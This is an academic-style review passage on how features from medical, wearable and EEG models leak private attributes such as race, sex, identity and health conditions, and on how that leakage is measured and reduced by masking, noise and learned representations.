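In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could infer patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which clinicians cannot do. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Burns and colleagues (2023) could predict race from the number of pixels at each grey level, with no information about the image's structure. Lotter (2024) found that technical settings such as the angle of view contributed substantially to the prediction of race.

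Features from a network trained to diagnose disease reveal less about race than features from one trained to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases, froze its encoder, and trained a classifier to predict race from the features. They used one image per patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier's AUC was 0.639 on patients from the same collection and 0.623 on patients from another collection, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

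Diagnostic models may encode race without using it to diagnose. Glocker and colleagues (2023) found small differences between racial groups in the features of disease models. A network trained only on everyday images encoded race about as strongly, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little racial information. The differences were larger in a foundation model. There is some evidence that models use age. When Askari and Golnari removed linearly readable sex, race and age from chest X-ray embeddings, the rate at which a classifier called ill patients healthy varied less between age groups. A model's use of race matters for fairness, but an attacker can exploit racial information in the features even if the model doesn't use it to diagnose.

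Sutariya and Petersen also tested whether preparing the images differently would make race harder to predict. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race on the outside collection from 0.623 to 0.593, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blanking out everything outside the lungs lowered it further, to 0.566, but the AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.742 to 0.696. For patients from the original collection, neither method made race much harder to predict, so an attacker with labelled images from the same source could still predict it almost as well.

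Chest X-rays can also identify people. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to judge whether two X-rays came from the same patient, and it reached an AUC of 0.994. Features not trained for this purpose did less well. Using foundation-model features, Nebbia and colleagues re-identified patients from 25.9% of chest X-rays and from 40% to 46% of two kinds of eye image. Engelmann and colleagues (2026) disputed these results, arguing that the matches came from nearly identical images rather than anything special about foundation models. The brain-scan study partly avoids this objection, because the researchers excluded repeat scans from the same session in MIRIAD.

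Some researchers consider the practical risk manageable. In a commentary covered by AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, a group led by Rui Santos argues that several factors already limit re-identification through foundation models and that safeguards in design and regulation could reduce it further.

### Smartwatches and consent

The largest body of evidence comes from wearable devices. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 15 million weeks of data from about 162,000 people in a study sponsored by Apple. The model converts each week of 27 hourly measures, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate, into one embedding. They compared it with an earlier model that computes embeddings from a watch's optical pulse sensor. To make predictions from the embeddings, they trained simple linear models and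 applied them to people whose data had not been used in that training.

The behavioural embeddings predicted age with an average error of 3.7 years, and the pulse embeddings with an error of 2.9 years. Both predicted sex almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.997. The behavioural results are partly circular, since the watch uses the wearer's stated age and sex to calculate some of the 27 measures. Erturk and colleagues do not raise this problem for the pulse embeddings, so the pulse results are stronger evidence of leakage.

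Identity may be easy to recover from the behavioural model's embeddings as well, although the researchers did not test this. Unlike the brain-scan encoders, the model was trained to give similar embeddings to different weeks of data from the same person, which is close to training it to recognise people.

This research sets out to predict health. Participants agreed to take part in a health study, and a watch that detects an infection could be valuable to its owner. The same predictions leak private information when people agreed only to some other use of their data. Combined behavioural and pulse embeddings distinguished weeks during or just after pregnancy from other weeks with an AUC of 0.921. If a fitness service stored such embeddings to recommend workouts, anyone with access to them and some labelled examples could try to find out which customers were pregnant.

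### Undisclosed diagnoses

There is less evidence on diagnoses than on sex and age. Both brain-scan collections include people with Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers did not try to infer the diagnosis from the embeddings. Tai excluded diagnosis from the EEG audit. A study by He and colleagues did test whether chest tubes, a health-related attribute beyond the authorised diagnosis, could be inferred for patients who were not in the training data.

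The wearable study covers far more conditions. Erturk and colleagues predicted 47 items of medical history and medication from the survey that participants completed when they joined. They compared the embeddings with a baseline that already included age, sex, body mass index and simple averages of the 27 measures. The behavioural embeddings beat it on 39 of the 47 items, but usually by little, with a median gain of 0.017 in AUC. Combined embeddings did better, as these AUCs show:

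| Condition | Baseline | Combined embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Active smoker | 0.777 | 0.881 |
| Depression | 0.728 | 0.799 |
| Diabetes | 0.814 | 0.872 |
| Heart failure | 0.824 | 0.889 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.872 | 0.867 |

For osteoporosis, the embeddings added nothing to what age, sex and basic measurements already revealed. A high AUC therefore does not necessarily mean that features expose a hidden illness, because an attacker who knew only someone's age and sex might guess almost as well. But this baseline includes the watch's own measurements, so the small gaps in the table understate how much the device reveals beyond demographics. Even among people of roughly the same age, the pulse embeddings predicted smoking with AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for the baseline.

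Most people flagged for a rare condition would still not have it. About 1% of the participants had heart failure. If a detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else, about 96% of the people it flagged would not have heart failure. An insurer or employer that used these predictions could still harm people, whether by learning of their condition or by wrongly believing they had it.

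## How is the leakage of a private attribute measured?

Most studies report how accurately an attacker predicts the private attribute, but that figure means little by itself. Of the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 1,423 show a chest tube, so an attacker who always answered "no tube" would be right 92.6% of the time without using the features. Leakage is what the attacker gains from the features, so any measure of it must compare how well the attacker does with and without them.

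Researchers have not always compared their attacks with a baseline that guesses the most common value every time. When Jayaraman and Evans reran earlier attacks on training records, this baseline matched or beat three of the attacks in three of the four tests.

### Accuracy corrected for guessing

Balanced accuracy corrects for groups of unequal size. For an attribute with K possible values, it is the average of the accuracy within each group:

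balanced accuracy = (1/K) · Σ Pr[guess = k | true value = k],

where the sum runs over all K values. Always answering "no tube" is right for every image without a tube and wrong for every image with one, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Any constant guess scores 1/K, however rare the attribute is.

As in the heart-failure example, most people flagged for a rare attribute may not have it, even when balanced accuracy is high.

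Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MaSS*, introduced another correction, the normalised accuracy gain. It places the attack on a scale from guessing to the accuracy possible without protection:

gain = max(0, (A − A_guess) / (A_unprotected − A_guess)).

The gain is (A − A_guess) / (A_unprotected − A_guess), where A is the attacker's accuracy on the protected data, A_guess is the accuracy of always choosing the most common value, and A_unprotected is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original data. Suppose guessing is right 55% of the time, an attack on unprotected features is right 95% of the time, and an attack on protected features is right 75% of the time. The gain is then (75 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 0.5, so half of the leakage remains.

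The normalised gain makes attributes comparable, but it hides the size of the original leak. If the unprotected features had raised accuracy only from 55% to 57%, an attack with 56% accuracy would also score 0.5. The score also makes the defence look better than it is if the attack on the protected features is poorly trained, and worse if the classifier on the original data is.

### Measuring what remains useful

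Researchers can measure utility on the same scale by replacing the private attribute with the task label. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages the normalised gains for the useful attributes and subtracts the average for the private ones. Some of the useful attributes are not used to train the defence, which tests whether the data would still be useful for unplanned purposes.

A single score that subtracts leakage from utility can be the same for very different releases. Releasing the original data preserves all the utility and all the leakage, so it scores 100% − 100% = 0. Releasing random numbers also scores zero, because it preserves neither.

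Utility also depends on whether the recipient can retrain the task classifier. *PASS* includes an experiment on recognising people's activities from phone motion sensors. When MaSS protected the data, a classifier retrained on the protected data had a normalised gain of 93.8% for activity, while one trained only on the original data had a gain of zero. A research partner who trains their own model could therefore use this defence, but an operator with a fixed classifier could not.

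Tai proposes a test that a defence passes if, at a single setting, it keeps utility above a chosen minimum and reduces leakage by at least a chosen amount. This prevents a researcher from reporting the privacy achieved with heavy noise alongside the utility achieved with light noise. But the test sets no limit on the leakage that remains, so a defence could pass by making a severe leak only slightly less severe.

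### Mutual information

Accuracy describes one attacker's guesses. Mutual information describes how much the features themselves tell about the attribute, whoever looks at them. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the private attribute S from seeing the features Z:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the features, and H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Entropy is measured in bits and equals −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of each value of the attribute. An attribute with two equally common values has one bit of entropy. Mutual information is zero only if the features and the attribute are statistically independent.

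Accuracy and information, measured in bits, do not fall at the same rate. If an attribute has two equally common values and errors are equally likely in both directions, a guess that is right 95% of the time gives 0.71 bits of information about the attribute, and one that is right 75% of the time gives 0.19. A defence that lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% would therefore remove 44% of the attacker's advantage over random guessing but 74% of the information.

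Researchers rarely know H(S|Z), so they have to estimate it. In *MaSS*, Chen and colleagues train a classifier to predict the attribute from the features, and use its average loss as the estimate. The loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the true value. The estimated leakage is then H(S) minus this loss. No classifier can have an average loss below H(S|Z) on the population, so a weak classifier makes the leakage look smaller than it is. If H(S) is one bit and the classifier's loss is 0.9 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.1 bits. A better classifier with a loss of 0.4 bits would give an estimate of 0.6 bits from the same features.

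### Why a large loss of information may not protect anyone

Some researchers instead measure I(X;Z), the total information that the released data Z carries about the raw input X. *Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure to evaluate Cloak, which adds noise to parts of an image or masks them. But a large drop in I(X;Z) does not guarantee protection for any particular attribute.

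Take a single feature with variance 1, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The noisy feature has variance 1 + s². Among all distributions with that variance, the Gaussian has the most entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives the most information that can get through:

I ≤ ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) bits.

The limit is 0.5 bits per value with s = 1 and 0.028 bits per value with s = 5. Even the lower limit leaves room for an attribute such as a person's sex, which takes only one bit to encode, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values and the limit for the whole image is therefore about 87 bits.

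Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the true total would be lower than 87 bits, but this doesn't necessarily help the defender. If 100 pixels carry the same signal, an attacker can average them, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 5 to 0.5. The limit for that one signal is then 1.16 bits, which is more than enough to encode sex.

Mireshghallah and colleagues' results show that an attribute needing one bit can survive the loss of most of the information in an image. On the UTKFace photographs, Cloak reduced the measured information by 85%, while accuracy at predicting sex fell by only 2.7%. Sex was the task label in that experiment, so Cloak was supposed to preserve it. The 85% figure is approximate. The software could not estimate information accurately for whole colour images, so the researchers averaged estimates from the separate colour channels.

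The number of bits used to store the features is an even poorer guide to leakage. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026), a company paper, describes compressing images of handwritten digits from 6,272 bits to 64 and presents this as a form of anonymisation. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone alive a different number, so 64 bits could easily encode a person's identity and many other attributes.

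Limiting the total information that features carry about an image protects every attribute if the limit is small enough, because the features cannot carry more information about one fact in the image than about the whole image. If the total were at most 0.01 bits, nobody could use the features to predict an evenly split attribute with more than about 56% accuracy. The same limit would apply to an evenly split task label, so the features would be almost useless.

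### Imputation and conditional leakage

The right baseline for measuring leakage is often higher than the accuracy of guessing the most common value. If a disease is more common in men, a reported diagnosis is already a clue to the person's sex. An attacker could infer sex from that clue without the features, which is called imputation. Conditional leakage is what the features reveal about sex among people with the same diagnosis.

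Jayaraman and Evans gave two attackers the same data but let only one use the trained model, to separate what the model adds from what imputation can achieve without it. Combining one earlier type of attack on training records with imputation made it much more successful, but only about as successful as imputation alone. They concluded that such attacks had mostly been exploiting population patterns.

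In the Texas hospital data, about 28% of patients were Hispanic. Among the 100 patients that imputation from 5,000 records ranked most likely to be Hispanic, about 62% were, compared with about 64% for the best attack using the model's internals. With 500 records, imputation's figure fell to about 39%, but an attack that combined it with the model's internals still reached about 62%, so access to the model made up for the attacker's lack of data.

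For features, the corresponding baseline is an attacker who has the same background data and the task label but not the features. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call what the task label reveals by itself "fundamental leakage". They measure what the features add as

log₂(accuracy with features and task label / accuracy with task label alone).

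Suppose an attacker who always guesses the attribute's most common value is right 55% of the time, that knowing the task label raises this accuracy to 65%, and that also seeing the features raises it to 78%. The features multiply the attacker's accuracy by 78/65 = 1.2, or 0.26 on this logarithmic scale. Comparing with the 55% baseline would give 0.50, which wrongly counts what the label had already revealed as leakage from the features. The largest value of the measure over all possible attributes is called maximal leakage.

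Subtracting imputation identifies the leakage that a defence could prevent, because changing the features cannot hide what the correct task label reveals. Imputation can still be harmful. Stadler and colleagues point out that a task label can reveal things its user never expected to disclose.

### The imputation ceiling

In November 2026, He and colleagues published a simple formula for how far the task label alone can take an attacker. It uses AUC (also written AUROC, for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how often an attack ranks a person with the attribute above one without it. For a task label and a private attribute that each have two values, the best AUC from the label alone is

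½ + |β|/2,

where β is the rate of positive task labels among people with the attribute minus the rate among people without it.

Suppose 70% of people with the attribute have a positive label, compared with 30% of people without it, so β = 0.4. Given one person from each group, we guess that the one with the positive label has the attribute. This guess is right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the other 42%, both people have the same label, so we guess at random and are right half the time. Overall, we are right in 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs, which matches the formula's ceiling of 0.70.

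He and colleagues prove that if the features reveal nothing about the attribute beyond the task label, no attack can exceed this ceiling. An AUC clearly above 0.70 would therefore demonstrate conditional leakage. But an AUC of 0.68 does not show that the features are safe, because it could arise in two very different ways:

- The features reveal only the task label, and do so with an AUC of 0.95. By exploiting the link between label and attribute, an attacker reaches 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.68. There is no conditional leakage.
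- The attacker's score is unrelated to the task label but ranks people correctly 68% of the time even when they have the same label. All of the attacker's success comes from conditional leakage.

In the chest X-rays, the task label was a collapsed lung, which was present in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one. β was therefore about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. After He and colleagues applied the erasure method LEACE, an attack using only the embeddings had an AUC of 0.804. Because this is below the ceiling, a hospital that checked only whether the attack predicted the tube better than the diagnosis did would have found no leak.

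They then measured the AUC separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. The weighted average, which they call conditional AUC, was 0.771, while an attacker who learns nothing within either group would score 0.5. The 95% interval, 0.744 to 0.797, was entirely above 0.578, the threshold they had set to allow for random variation in the attack. A weakness is that each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and comparisons involving those images made up about half of the average. Some erasure methods now target this conditional leakage directly.

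Testing within groups is not enough if the attacker does not know which group each person belongs to. In an example from He and colleagues, a feature equals 1 when exactly one of the task label and the private attribute is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the label and the attribute are independent coin tosses, the feature alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can work out the attribute with certainty. The test attacker should therefore receive the true task label along with the features.

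### Averages and the worst case

Average measures such as accuracy and AUC can miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have an illness, and the features identify 20 of them with certainty but reveal nothing about anyone else. Accuracy rises only from 99.0% to 99.2%, and AUC from 0.5 to 0.6, even though 20 people have lost their privacy completely.

Jayaraman and Evans's count of correct guesses among the top 100 records is better at revealing such cases, but it also needs a baseline. In US census data, where about 6% of people were Asian, imputation from 5,000 records guessed about 91% of its top 100 correctly without using the model. The baseline can also be unstable, since imputation was right 55% of the time with 50 records but only 25% with 500. An attack that combined imputation with the model's internals was right 73% of the time with 50 records and 85% with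 500, so its advantage was 18 percentage points in the first case and 60 in the second.

Researchers who study random defences also worry about rare outputs that reveal a lot. If software releases pure noise 999 times out of 1,000 and the original photograph once, it reveals on average about 0.001 bits about an evenly split attribute, but the person whose photograph is released has no protection. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) introduced a measure for a single released output. It compares an attacker's best guess before and after seeing that output, and takes the worst case over everything the attacker might want to know. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) cites rare but revealing outputs as the reason to prefer this measure to an average.

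Worst-case measures are harder to check by experiment. Someone who tested the photograph software 500 times would have about a 61% chance of seeing only noise. To rule out any other output, the tester has to know how the software works.

### When an attack finds nothing

Stadler and colleagues define leakage relative to the best possible attacker, but in practice researchers train a particular classifier on limited data, and a better classifier might find more. In tests by He and colleagues on the CelebA face photographs, the choice of classifier made a large difference. After erasure, a linear classifier had an average AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees. On new people, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the same erased embeddings.

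The attacker also has to train on data that has gone through the defence. In the motion-sensor experiment, MaSS had learned to defeat the particular classifier used in its training, which had a normalised gain of only 1.3% for gender. A new classifier, trained after the defence had stopped changing, had a gain of 65.1%.

Likewise, when one attack on training records fails, another may succeed. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues called exact inference infeasible after their attacks failed. A year later, Jayaraman and Evans identified the ten neurons in a model whose activity correlated most strongly with Hispanic ethnicity. In one run, 76 records scored high on those neurons even though imputation had rated them unlikely to belong to Hispanic patients, and 41 of them were in fact Hispanic patients' records. The two studies also defined leakage differently. Zhao and colleagues asked whether the model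 exposed its training records in particular, while Jayaraman and Evans counted anything an attacker could learn with the model but not without it.

Even a conditional AUC of 0.5 does not show that conditional leakage is absent. The attacker may have missed a complicated pattern, or a score of 0.6 in one group may have cancelled out a score of 0.4 in the other. He et al. therefore recommend reporting each group separately and testing nonlinear attackers. Better tests make a missed leak less likely, but only a proof can cover untried attackers, and only if its assumptions about the data and the defence are true.

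## How is it decided which features to protect?

Adding the same amount of noise to every feature hides private information, but it also damages information that the task needs. Selective defences therefore first score each feature on how much it helps the task and how much it reveals about the private attribute.

### Two scores for each feature

The two scores produce four cases:

| | Reveals little | Reveals a lot |
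|---|---|---|
| Helps the task a lot | Keep it | Hard case: removing it harms the task, and keeping it leaks |
| Helps the task little | Remove it if convenient, since it may reveal something nobody tested | Remove it first |

*Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (Shaowang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing which features to keep as a knapsack problem. Each feature f has a value v_f for the task and a score c_f for how much it helps to identify the user. If both add up across features, the defender wants to keep the set with the lowest total c_f whose total v_f is at least V.

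A quick approximation is to keep the features with the lowest ratio of leakage to value until their total value reaches V. Suppose feature A has value 10 and leakage 9, B has value 8 and leakage 2, and C has value 5 and leakage 1. If the task needs a total value of 13, the defender keeps B and C, with a total leakage of 3. Ordinary feature selection, based only on accuracy, would start with A.

In *Privacy Protectability*, Shi, Zhang and Wang (2023) use the two scores to estimate whether selective protection can work. They call a feature protectable if its score for the private attribute is below a threshold, then calculate what share of the total task score comes from protectable features. On street video from New York, with faces as the private information, the share was about 0.75 for detecting traffic lights and 0.3 for estimating crowd density. The lower share for crowd density makes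 sense because estimating it requires looking at people, unlike finding a traffic light.

Shi and colleagues' test on face photographs is less convincing. With gender as the private attribute, the share was 0.90 for detecting an open mouth and 0.23 for detecting eyeglasses. After protection, the gender attack in the open-mouth test was right only 19.76% of the time, which they count as excellent privacy. But the attribute has only two values, so an attacker could reverse every answer and be right about 80% of the time. Their measure of success, task accuracy divided by attack accuracy, would then fall from 4.17 to about 1.03, slightly below the 1.08 they report for eyeglasses.

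### Scoring what a feature reveals

The F-value comes from analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard statistical method. It compares how much a feature differs between groups, such as men and women, with how much it varies within each group:

F = [Σ_c n_c (x̄_c − x̄)² / (C − 1)] / [Σ_c Σ_{i∈c} (x_i − x̄_c)² / (N − C)].

Here C is the number of groups, n_c is the number of measurements in group c, x̄_c is that group's mean, N is the total number of measurements and x̄ is their overall mean.

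Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 for three women and 4, 5 and 6 for three men. The group means are 2 and 5, and the overall mean is 3.5. The top of the fraction is 3 × 1.5² + 3 × 1.5² = 13.5, and the bottom is (2 + 2) / 4 = 1, so F = 13.5. If the values were 1, 3 and 5 for women and 2, 4 and 6 for men, the groups would overlap heavily and F would be 0.375.

The F-value is quick to calculate and requires no model, but it grows with the number of measurements. Copying each of the six values in the first example ten times would raise F from 13.5 to about 196, even though an attacker would learn nothing new. The F-value also compares only the means. If women always had intermediate values of a feature and men had either very high or very low ones, the two means could be equal, making F zero even though the feature would reveal sex perfectly.

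Mutual information, which measures how much seeing the feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute, would detect that pattern. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes a method called the privacy funnel, in which the defender looks for features that have as little mutual information as possible with the private attribute while keeping a required amount with the task label. Estimating mutual information is easy for one feature but needs far more data for many features together.

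The private score should be tied to a particular attribute. Shaowang and colleagues tested a score based on how much new information a feature adds to the others, regardless of what that information is about. They found that features with high scores often did not help to identify anyone.

Other scores come from a model that predicts the attribute. *Model-Agnostic Utility-Preserving Biometric Information Anonymization* (2024) mostly uses random-forest importance, which measures how much a feature helps a collection of decision trees to separate the groups. A Shapley value instead divides the credit for a prediction among the features. It averages what feature i adds to every possible set S of the other features:

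φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and ν(S) is how well a model can predict the attribute from that set.

Suppose an attacker beats guessing by 10 percentage points with feature A, by 20 with B and by 40 with both. A adds 10 points on its own and 20 when the attacker already has B, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. B adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values sum to the 40 points the attacker gains with both features.

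The number of possible feature sets doubles with each extra feature, reaching 131,072 for 17 features. Li, Gui and Wu (2025), in *Towards Explainable Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning via Shapley Value-Guided Noise Injection*, trained a model for each combination of a few groups of attributes. The total running time rose from about 18 hours with two groups to 80 hours with five. They scored each group's contribution to task accuracy, but scoring leakage in the same way would be just as slow. Shi and colleagues reduced the computation about a thousandfold by sampling sets at random and estimating mutual information instead of running the network.

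SHAP, a popular software tool, uses Shapley values to explain a model's individual predictions. The importance scores it gives to features depend partly on how engineers encode the data. In an example from *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), replacing exact ages with ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. A defender who relied on such a ranking could choose to protect different features after a routine change to the data format.

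### Scoring what the task needs

Any of these scores can also measure a feature's importance to the task if the task label replaces the private attribute. A defender who has the task model can instead determine importance by examining the model's internals.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output among its input features by working backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share of the output, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its two inputs contribute 6 and 2, they get 7.5 and 2.5. In *Adaptive Laplace Mechanism*, Phan, Wu and colleagues (2017) averaged the features' relevance scores over a data set and added more noise to the less relevant features. They aimed to protect training records, but the same scores could guide the protection of features when the model is in use.

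The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how quickly each output changes as each feature changes. A defender can use it to find unimportant features, and also combinations of changes that leave the output the same. Suppose the task score is x₁ − x₂. Both features matter, but the defender could add the same random number to both, however large it is, without changing the score.

Ha, Schlegel and colleagues find such directions in neural networks (*Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, 2026). They calculate the Jacobian J for many public examples, average JᵀJ, and find the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvector is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds to changes in that direction. In the example above, the eigenvalue is 2 for changes that move the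 features apart and 0 for changes that shift them by the same amount. Ha and colleagues then concentrate the noise in the directions with small eigenvalues, while keeping a formal privacy guarantee.

A third approach is to measure tolerance to noise directly. Cloak, for example, learns how much noise can be added to each part of an image before performance on the task drops.

The scores have different requirements:

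| Score | Labels | Access to a model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-value | Private attribute | None | Very light |
| Mutual information | Private attribute | None | Light for one feature, heavy for many together |
| Shapley value | Private attribute | A model that predicts the attribute | Up to 2ⁿ sets for n features |
| Relevance propagation | None, once the task model exists | All layers of the task model | One backward pass per example |
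| Jacobian | None, once the task model exists | Derivatives of the task model | One backward pass per output and example |
| Noise tolerance | Task label | Usually derivatives of the task model | A training run |

The last three need no private labels, which helps when a defender cannot collect people's race or diagnoses, or does not know which attribute an attacker will want. But they identify only the features that the task does not need, so they cannot tell which of the useful features leak private attributes.

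### The NeuroPriv study

*NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) applied private-side scores to brain-wave recordings from 36 people. The task was to tell whether someone was resting or doing mental arithmetic. The private attributes were sex, age group (one of three) and identity.

Seventeen features described each short stretch of recording. Ten were the absolute and relative power in five frequency bands: delta (the slowest), theta, alpha, beta and gamma (the fastest). Four were ratios, such as alpha power to beta power, and three compared power in different parts of the head. Wearable devices often send features like these instead of the recording, partly because engineers assume the features are safer.

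Gomasta and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on the features and reported the best result for each label. Balanced accuracy was 0.788 for the task (chance 0.5), 0.858 for sex (chance 0.5), 0.789 for age (chance 0.333) and 0.692 for identity (chance 0.028). The classifiers predicted a person's sex more accurately than whether the person was doing arithmetic.

They then calculated an F-value for each feature and private attribute. The top three were:

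| Attribute | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Absolute theta power (75.1) | Relative theta power (53.2) | Alpha/beta ratio (41.0) |
| Age | Relative beta power (42.7) | Temporal–frontal alpha asymmetry (41.9) | Left–right beta asymmetry (39.1) |
| Identity | Absolute beta power (116.6) | Relative beta power (49.7) | Alpha/beta ratio (46.7) |

No feature is in the top three for all three attributes, so a defender who masked only the features that best reveal sex would leave the strongest clues to age unmasked. The order of these F-values is more informative than their sizes, because each person contributed many stretches of recording, which raises F just as copying the measurements did in the earlier example. Values for identity, which has 36 groups, are also not directly comparable with values for sex, which has two.

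Gomasta and colleagues combined the scores for the three attributes into one ranking and masked the top-ranked features by setting them to zero, which was each feature's mean after rescaling. They did not score how important each feature was to the task, the other half of the two-score decision, but checked task accuracy after masking. They also tried adding Gaussian noise to every feature, with a standard deviation of up to 0.30 times the feature's own.

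| Protection | Task | Sex | Age | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.691 | 0.322 | 0.718 |
| Top 1 masked | 0.617 | 0.674 | 0.360 | 0.715 |
| Top 3 masked | 0.611 | 0.676 | 0.360 | 0.642 |
| Top 5 masked | 0.588 | 0.683 | 0.377 | 0.536 |
| Top 8 masked | 0.608 | 0.664 | 0.363 | 0.518 |
| Noise of 0.30 | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.415 | 0.594 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.028 |

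Masking eight of the 17 features cut identification accuracy from 0.718 to 0.518 and left task accuracy at 0.608. The attacker could still pick the right person out of 36 about half the time. Accuracy at inferring sex fell only from 0.691 to 0.664, so the attacker kept about 86% of its advantage over guessing. Adding noise protected sex better than masking did, but protected identity less well.

The results for age provide little evidence about either defence. Gomasta and colleagues point out that age became easier to predict after both masking and noise, but the attack on the unprotected features was already slightly worse than guessing, so there was no measured leak to remove. With so few people, the increases may be due to chance. Accuracy on the task was also only 0.608 in this experiment, which left little room for a defence to lower it noticeably.

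Their main proposal replaces the 17 features with a learned representation. The software first adds the product of every pair of features, which makes 153 numbers, and an encoder compresses these into a shorter list. The researchers trained the encoder by gradient reversal, which rewards it for helping the task and penalises it for helping classifiers that predict the private attributes. They then tested the result with newly trained attackers:

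| Features | Task | Sex | Age | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.788 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 0.692 |
| Learned representation | 0.781 | 0.563 | 0.467 | 0.206 |

These figures cannot be compared directly with those for masking and noise, because Gomasta and colleagues used different training and test splits in the two experiments. Even for the unprotected features, accuracy for age was 0.789 with one split and 0.322 with the other. They warn against direct comparison, yet they also conclude that the learned representation is more effective than masking or noise. To show that, they would have had to test all three on the same split.

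The identity test must have used the same people in its training and test data, since an attacker can only identify people whose recordings it was trained on. The paper does not say whether the tests for sex and age did the same. If they did, the attackers could have predicted sex and age by recognising individuals, which would fit with how sharply accuracy for age fell when the data were divided the other way. The learned representation might then have reduced accuracy for sex and age mainly by making people harder to recognise, and its effect for people who were not in the training data would remain unknown.

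### Why scores for single features fail

Masking a feature does little if the remaining features can replace it. In NeuroPriv, absolute beta power had the highest F-value for identity. But beta power equals alpha power divided by the alpha/beta ratio, so if alpha power is 6 and the ratio is 2, an attacker can calculate that beta power is 3. The 17 features contain many such relationships, because the relative powers and ratios all come from the same five bands. This may be why masking the top-ranked feature lowered identification accuracy only from 0.718 to 0.715.

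Two features can also reveal something together that neither reveals alone. Suppose feature A is the strength of a person's signal at one electrode, which varies widely between people but not between the sexes. Feature B is the same strength at a second electrode, plus one unit for men. Feature A contains no information about sex, and B contains almost none, because the extra unit is small compared with the differences between people. Both would get low F-values, so a defender would keep them. An attacker could then learn everyone's sex by subtracting A from B.

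Shapley values would detect this pair because they measure features in combination, but they understate how much each duplicate reveals. Suppose three identical features each let an attacker beat guessing by 30 points, and having all three adds nothing. Each then gets a Shapley value of 10. With a threshold of 12, all three would be protectable under Shi and colleagues' definition, even though any one of them gives the attacker the full 30 points.

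Scoring features one at a time can also make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose the task depends on the sum of two features and identity depends on their difference, and the sum reveals nothing about the difference. Each feature then scores high for both the task and identity, which is the hard case. But the defender can release the sum alone, which preserves the task and hides identity. A learned representation can combine features in this way, whereas masking can only keep or discard the original ones. No combination will help when the task depends on the private attribute itself.

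This matters especially for embeddings, whose individual numbers often have no meaning of their own. Rotating an embedding changes every feature's score but not the total information.

### Testing sets of features

The alternative is to test whole sets of features. Shaowang and colleagues train two models on each candidate set, one for the task and one to identify users. They discard sets that lose too much task accuracy, then choose the remaining set on which the second model is least accurate. Because they retrain the second model for every set, their test accounts for features that can substitute for removed ones and features that reveal more together than separately, at least where their type of classifier can use them.

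Testing every set of features takes hours when there are more than about 15, so Shaowang and colleagues first use single-feature scores to reduce the list to between 10 and 15. This step can discard features that would have been useful together. NeuroPriv's 17 features are close to the practical limit for an exhaustive search, and an embedding of 512 numbers is far beyond it.

The method was tested on seven data sets, mostly of network traffic, where groups of internet addresses sometimes stood in for users. It worked best on a set with 36 summary statistics about traffic from household devices. Keeping only three of these reduced accuracy at recognising the type of device slightly, from 95.62% to 94.78%, while accuracy at telling nine users apart fell from 69.52% to 52.82%. In data from body-worn and other sensors, accuracy at telling four people apart fell from 99.87% to 66.46%, but accuracy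 at recognising their activity also fell, from 87.77% to 81.68%.

The method did worst on 3,285 features that each recorded a single bit of network traffic. Identification fell from 91.63% to 77.84%, and task accuracy fell almost as much, from 95.52% to 84.95%. Each bit carried a little information about both the task and the user, so the researchers could remove few features without reducing task accuracy.

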